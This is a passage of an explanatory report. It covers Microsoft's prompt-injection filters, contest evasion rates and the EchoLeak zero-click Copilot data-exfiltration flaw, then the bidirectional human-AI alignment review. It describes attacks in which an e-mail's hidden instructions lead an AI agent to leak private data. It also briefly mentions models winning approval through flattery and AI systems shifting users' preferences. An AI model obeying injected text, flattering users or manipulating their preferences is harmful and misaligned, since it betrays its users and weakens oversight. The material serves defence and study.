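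The contest was probably harder for the filter than everyday use, because participants knew which defences they faced, got feedback on each attempt and lost nothing by failing. Microsoft has also had time to improve the classifier since then. But someone who wants a particular company's secrets can be just as persistent, so the figures are a reasonable indication of the risk from determined attackers.

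Combining the detectors worked much better, catching 99.8% of the first-phase attacks, but it also flagged 10% of the Enron e-mails, too many for a product. Fewer than 1% of all first-phase attempts got through every stage, from reaching the assistant to sending the right message. In the second phase, nobody succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the contest's two models, when all the defences were running. These results support Microsoft's use of several layers, but not the idea that a filter catches whatever the other layers miss.

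Newer models resist the same attacks better, even without the contest's filters. When Abdelnabi and colleagues tried the contest's successful attacks on models that had not been in it, 58% worked on GPT-4o and about 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning.

Microsoft may find it hard to measure how well a filter works on customers' data. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) point out in *CorrectGuard* that privacy rules can prevent a company's staff from reading the text a filter checks. The company can then see what the filter decided but not whether it was right, and scores on public tests may be a poor guide. The three Microsoft researchers tested three openly available filters, not including Prompt Shields, on 13 collections of attacks, harmful requests and harmless text. On average, the filters missed 46% to 59% of what they should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the rest.

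### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker obtain private data by sending the user an e-mail. The user did not have to open the message or click on anything, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Aim described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the official record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

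Microsoft took five months to fix it. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was very long for such a flaw. He said the delay was partly because the problem was new and Microsoft had to find and brief the right teams. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found related problems in May. When Aim published its findings in June, Microsoft said it had updated its products and that no customers had been affected or needed to do anything. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft also said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

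The university published its assurance in 2026, after these events. It is wrong as a guarantee, because EchoLeak got past all of Copilot's defences, not just one filter. It would be fair to make the weaker claim that Microsoft knew of no customer who had lost data through this flaw before the fix. But outside researchers found the flaw, after spending about three months taking the product apart.

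INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes a later flaw in Copilot for Word, also with a severity score of 9.3. In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed another flaw in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Microsoft rated it critical, despite a score of only 6.5, and said it had already fixed the flaw and knew of no attacks. Both records use the general label "command injection" without explaining how an attack would work, so they are weak evidence about Prompt Shields.

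Gruss blames EchoLeak on the basic design of AI agents, which process trusted and untrusted text together. He thinks a lasting solution needs either extra controls for each application or a design that separates instructions from data more clearly. Microsoft's researchers are working on the second approach with FIDES, a system that uses information-flow control. This established security technique tracks where data came from and restricts what software can do with it.

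## Bidirectional human-AI alignment

Microsoft builds its filters on the assumption that Copilot should work for its user, not for whoever wrote the e-mail it is reading. Alignment research studies, more broadly, whose wishes an AI system should follow and how to make sure it follows them. Ghosh has worked on alignment since at least 2024 in a large group led by Hua Shen, a computer scientist then at the University of Michigan and now an assistant professor at NYU Shanghai.

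The group's main work, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), reviews 411 papers and argues that most researchers treat alignment as a one-way process of fitting AI to people. It calls for researchers to study how people adapt to AI as well, because people and AI keep changing each other.

### What alignment means

The review starts from an earlier definition by Michael Terry and others, in which alignment means ensuring that an AI system produces the outcomes its creator or user intends, without undesirable side effects. Drawing largely on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, Shen and colleagues compare six goals the system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences (as shown by behaviour), informed desires, interests or values.

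Suppose a man who has lost his savings at online poker asks an assistant to find a site with higher stakes. An assistant that follows instructions will find one, and an assistant that follows his past behaviour might suggest one before he asks. One that follows the wishes he would have if he were rational and well informed would probably try to talk him out of it.

Shen and colleagues choose values as the goal, meaning that AI should do what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it. In the poker case, the answer depends on whether the man's freedom or his welfare matters more, and people disagree about that. The group accepts such disagreement and wants AI to reflect different people's values rather than a single moral theory. They acknowledge that this leaves open which values to use and who should choose them.

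### Two directions and four questions

Bidirectional human-AI alignment combines aligning AI to humans with aligning humans to AI. The first means using what people specify to train, steer and customise AI. The second means studying how people's thinking and behaviour change around AI, and helping them to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to it. "Humans" here includes people who never use AI but are affected by it. The group sorts existing research under four questions, two for each direction.

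People usually specify their values to AI systems explicitly, for example by rating answers, but they can also reveal them unintentionally. If a user rejects two of the three sentences a writing assistant offers, those rejections give some information about what the user wants. The group adapted a list of values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and added what people want from AI tools, such as usability, for a total of 69 examples. None of the surveyed papers examined loyalty or environmental protection. Ambition and social power were also unstudied, but not every unstudied value is a gap, since few people want a chatbot to be ambitious.

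**How can developers build those values into AI?** The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial at NeurIPS, describe in three steps. People write sample answers for a model to imitate. They then rank several of its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. Finally, developers train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A common way to turn rankings into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula:

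P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. If 70% of raters prefer A, the formula fits when A's score is about 0.85 higher than B's. A model trained on these scores will favour A for everyone, including the 30% who preferred B. The review warns that training on preferences can neglect marginalised groups in this way.

Mitchell Gordon presented an alternative called jury learning in the tutorial. A developer who wants to detect toxic comments chooses the make-up of a 12-person jury, such as how many members should be parents. The software picks matching people from those who labelled the training data, predicts how each would judge the comment, and combines the predictions. When participants in a study chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications differed from those of a standard model trained on combined labels. The differences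 were most common on divisive subjects such as racism.

**How can people learn to understand and criticise AI?** Shen and a co-author had earlier tested explanations of AI decisions that researchers and developers considered effective, and found that the explanations did not help people who were trying to find a system's errors.

**How do people and society change their behaviour in response to AI?** The review cites a study in which an AI writing assistant changed how people wrote, how well they wrote and how they thought about writing. Those changes affect what the next assistant should do, and the group thinks one-way alignment misses this kind of feedback.

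### How the group reviewed the literature

The group began with 34,213 papers published between January 2019 and January 2024, mostly at conferences on human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,136. The researchers then kept the 411 that could help answer at least one of six questions about human values and people's interaction with AI.

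Thirteen people coded the papers by marking relevant passages and giving them short labels. Shen coded all 411, and the other twelve each took a share, so every paper had two coders. After the team built the framework from these labels, two authors independently recorded which parts of it each paper covered, with an agreement of 0.78.

That figure is a raw rate of agreement, so it includes agreement by chance. If two coders each marked a topic as present in 20% of papers at random, they would still agree on 68% of all papers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An agreement of 78% would then be less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The actual chance rate depends on how common each topic was, but the counts for individual topics are probably less reliable than a reader would assume from the 0.78 figure.

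### What the literature lacks

On the AI side, the group found little research on implicit or simulated feedback, or on customising a model while people are using it. On the human side, they found too little on teaching people about AI, checking deployed systems against ethical values, and the effects of AI on society. Most studies of collaboration assumed that the AI was a less capable assistant. That assumption was already questionable for the long term in 2024 and is much weaker now.

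Some of these gaps may be due to where the group searched. They did not systematically search education journals, which probably publish much of the research on teaching people about AI. They used FAccT and AIES, two AI ethics conferences where researchers would naturally publish audits of AI systems, mainly to fill holes in the framework afterwards. The evidence for a shortage in mainstream computing research is therefore stronger than the evidence for a shortage overall.

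The group concedes that the review is not exhaustive and that the papers and the team come mainly from computing, with little from psychology or the social study of science. They also focused on text and English, which is awkward because they want AI to reflect many cultures. Paper Notes' *Position*, an unsigned summary of the version published in 2025, adds that nobody has tested the framework experimentally and that it lacks a way to settle conflicts between groups' values.

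### Ghosh's part and the section on evaluation

Ghosh is third of the 24 authors. According to the statement of contributions, she led the team that handled papers on language processing and AI, while Tiffany Knearem, then at Google, led the team for human-computer interaction. Ghosh prepared her team's weekly meetings, filtered and coded papers, contributed ideas for the framework and analysis, and helped write the section on evaluating AI. Shen started and ran the project. Its leading advisers were Paul Resnick and David Jurgens of Michigan and Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind.

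The section Ghosh worked on deals with how to tell whether a system reflects the values its developers intended. In human-in-the-loop evaluation, people judge the system's answers, either alone or together with a language model. Automatic evaluation leaves people out and takes three main forms:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule.
- A human simulator is a program that plays the part of a user.
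- A distribution comparison measures how far a model's answers differ from people's. If 60% of people agree with a statement and a model agrees with it in 90% of its answers, the gap is 30 percentage points.

The group found far fewer studies of evaluation involving people than of automatic evaluation. This is unsurprising because automatic tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but someone still has to check that their scores match human judgement. Ghosh faced this problem in later work, when her team used a language model to label answers to multi-hop questions.

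The review's exclusion criteria rule out language-processing papers on "adversarial and defense", Ghosh's main subject at Microsoft, along with translation, games and many other specialised tasks. This kept the project manageable, but attacks are also an alignment problem. In a jailbreak, the user's wishes conflict with the developer's, and a hidden instruction introduces an outsider's wishes. The review's four questions mostly rest on the assumption that people give a system feedback in good faith.

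### Three challenges for the future

The most immediate challenge, which the group calls the "specification game", is to tell an AI system what people want precisely enough that it can't follow the wording without doing what they meant. Developers often train on an easily measured substitute, such as users' approval, which a model can earn by flattering people. The group suggests combining different people's values through democratic methods and designing interfaces that help people express wishes they find hard to put into words.

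Co-evolution is a longer-term problem, because people's values change and AI may be one of the causes. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), which adopts bidirectional alignment, describes a small-scale case, criteria drift, in which users change their standards for a model's output as they see more of it. A model trained on their first opinions would then be out of date. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) criticises researchers for treating alignment as something to do once and then maintain. Shen and colleagues propose updating models continually and trying to forecast how values will change, though forecasting sounds much harder than updating.

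The last challenge is to keep this mutual adaptation safe as AI becomes more independent. A system may take intermediate steps that people would not approve of, even when they approve of its goal. The group wants developers to break goals into steps that people can inspect and stop, and wants people to have training, monitoring dashboards and alerts that help them intervene in time.

### The objection to aligning people

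The group's definition of "aligning humans to AI" includes criticising AI as well as adapting to it. This partly answers the objection that the phrase seems to let companies build whatever they like and expect the public to get used to it. People who have learned to find a system's errors are less likely to accept everything it produces. The group's survey also covers research on when people should reject an AI tool, and their plans for safe adaptation depend on people being able to stop one.

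The group does not explain how to decide whether people should adapt or developers should change the system. Its discussion of society's reactions to AI includes efforts to "re-calibrate societal acceptance, and manage potential backlash", but managing a backlash is the wrong response if the backlash is justified.

People may also adapt without noticing. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes "epistemic drift", in which people gradually adopt a machine's criteria and become worse at judging its recommendations. Their agreement with the system would rise, so a simple measure of alignment could show an improvement.

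In her part of the NeurIPS tutorial, Shen used a model by Micah Carroll and others to present a related problem, that an AI system can influence the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Suppose a reader values a calm news feed at 5 and an angry one at 2. After a month of the angry feed, the reader values it at 8 and the calm one at 3. The angry feed is the better choice by the new preferences, even though it was the worse one by the original preferences. The model represents this change by making the reward depend on the person's state of mind, including beliefs and emotions, but researchers still have to decide which preferences should count.

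Direct criticism of the group's framework is hard to find, but others who study mutual adaptation have similar concerns. *Co-Alignment* (2025) reports that letting both sides adapt made a system 23% more robust in unfamiliar situations, though the experiments used simulated people. The method sets a mathematical limit on the adaptation, but the researchers concede that deciding how far AI should influence human thinking needs wider discussion. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, treats such influence as both an ethical and a political risk, because a few developers may choose the values of a system that affects everyone.

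The definition therefore rules out simply training people to accept AI. It offers less protection against a gradual change that nobody chose.

### From preprint to workshops

After the preprint came out in June 2024, Shen, Knearem, Ghosh and three others wrote *ValueCompass*, on basic values for human-AI alignment. In April 2025, the wider group organised two events in the same week, each described in a paper titled *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) set out plans for a special interest group, a kind of discussion session, at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2025) announced a workshop on machine learning methods at the ICLR conference.

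The organisers later wrote that the workshop had received more than 100 submissions and that over 100 people had filled the room at CHI. They gave these figures in a proposal for another CHI workshop, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), so they had a reason to stress the demand. They planned the new workshop for 30 to 50 people in Barcelona in April 2026.

The review appeared at NeurIPS in December 2025 as a position paper, a format for arguing a point of view. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis than the preprint on urging researchers to state what they mean by alignment. The framework seems to have changed little. Shen's tutorial slides, which cite the NeurIPS paper, have the same three challenges and the same numbers of main questions and sub-questions as the preprint. Paper Notes also gives the same numbers of papers and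 the same agreement rate. The slides now refer to aligning humans "with" AI instead of "to" it, which sounds less like asking people to submit.

| Date | Work or event | Ghosh's place |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Review, preprint | Third of 24 authors |
| September 2024 | *ValueCompass* | Third of 6 authors |
| April 2025 | CHI special interest group | Third of 11 authors |
| April 2025 | ICLR workshop | Third of 15 organisers |
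| December 2025 | NeurIPS position paper | Third of 21 authors in the conference's listing |
| December 2025 | NeurIPS tutorial | Not a speaker |
| April 2026 | CHI workshop | Not among the 11 organisers |

Ghosh may still be part of the programme, although she did not help organise the 2026 workshop. Only four of the 11 organisers of the 2025 CHI session returned as organisers in 2026: Shen, Knearem, Tanu Mitra and Yang Li. The proposal also mentions a companion workshop for machine learning researchers, but does not name its organisers.
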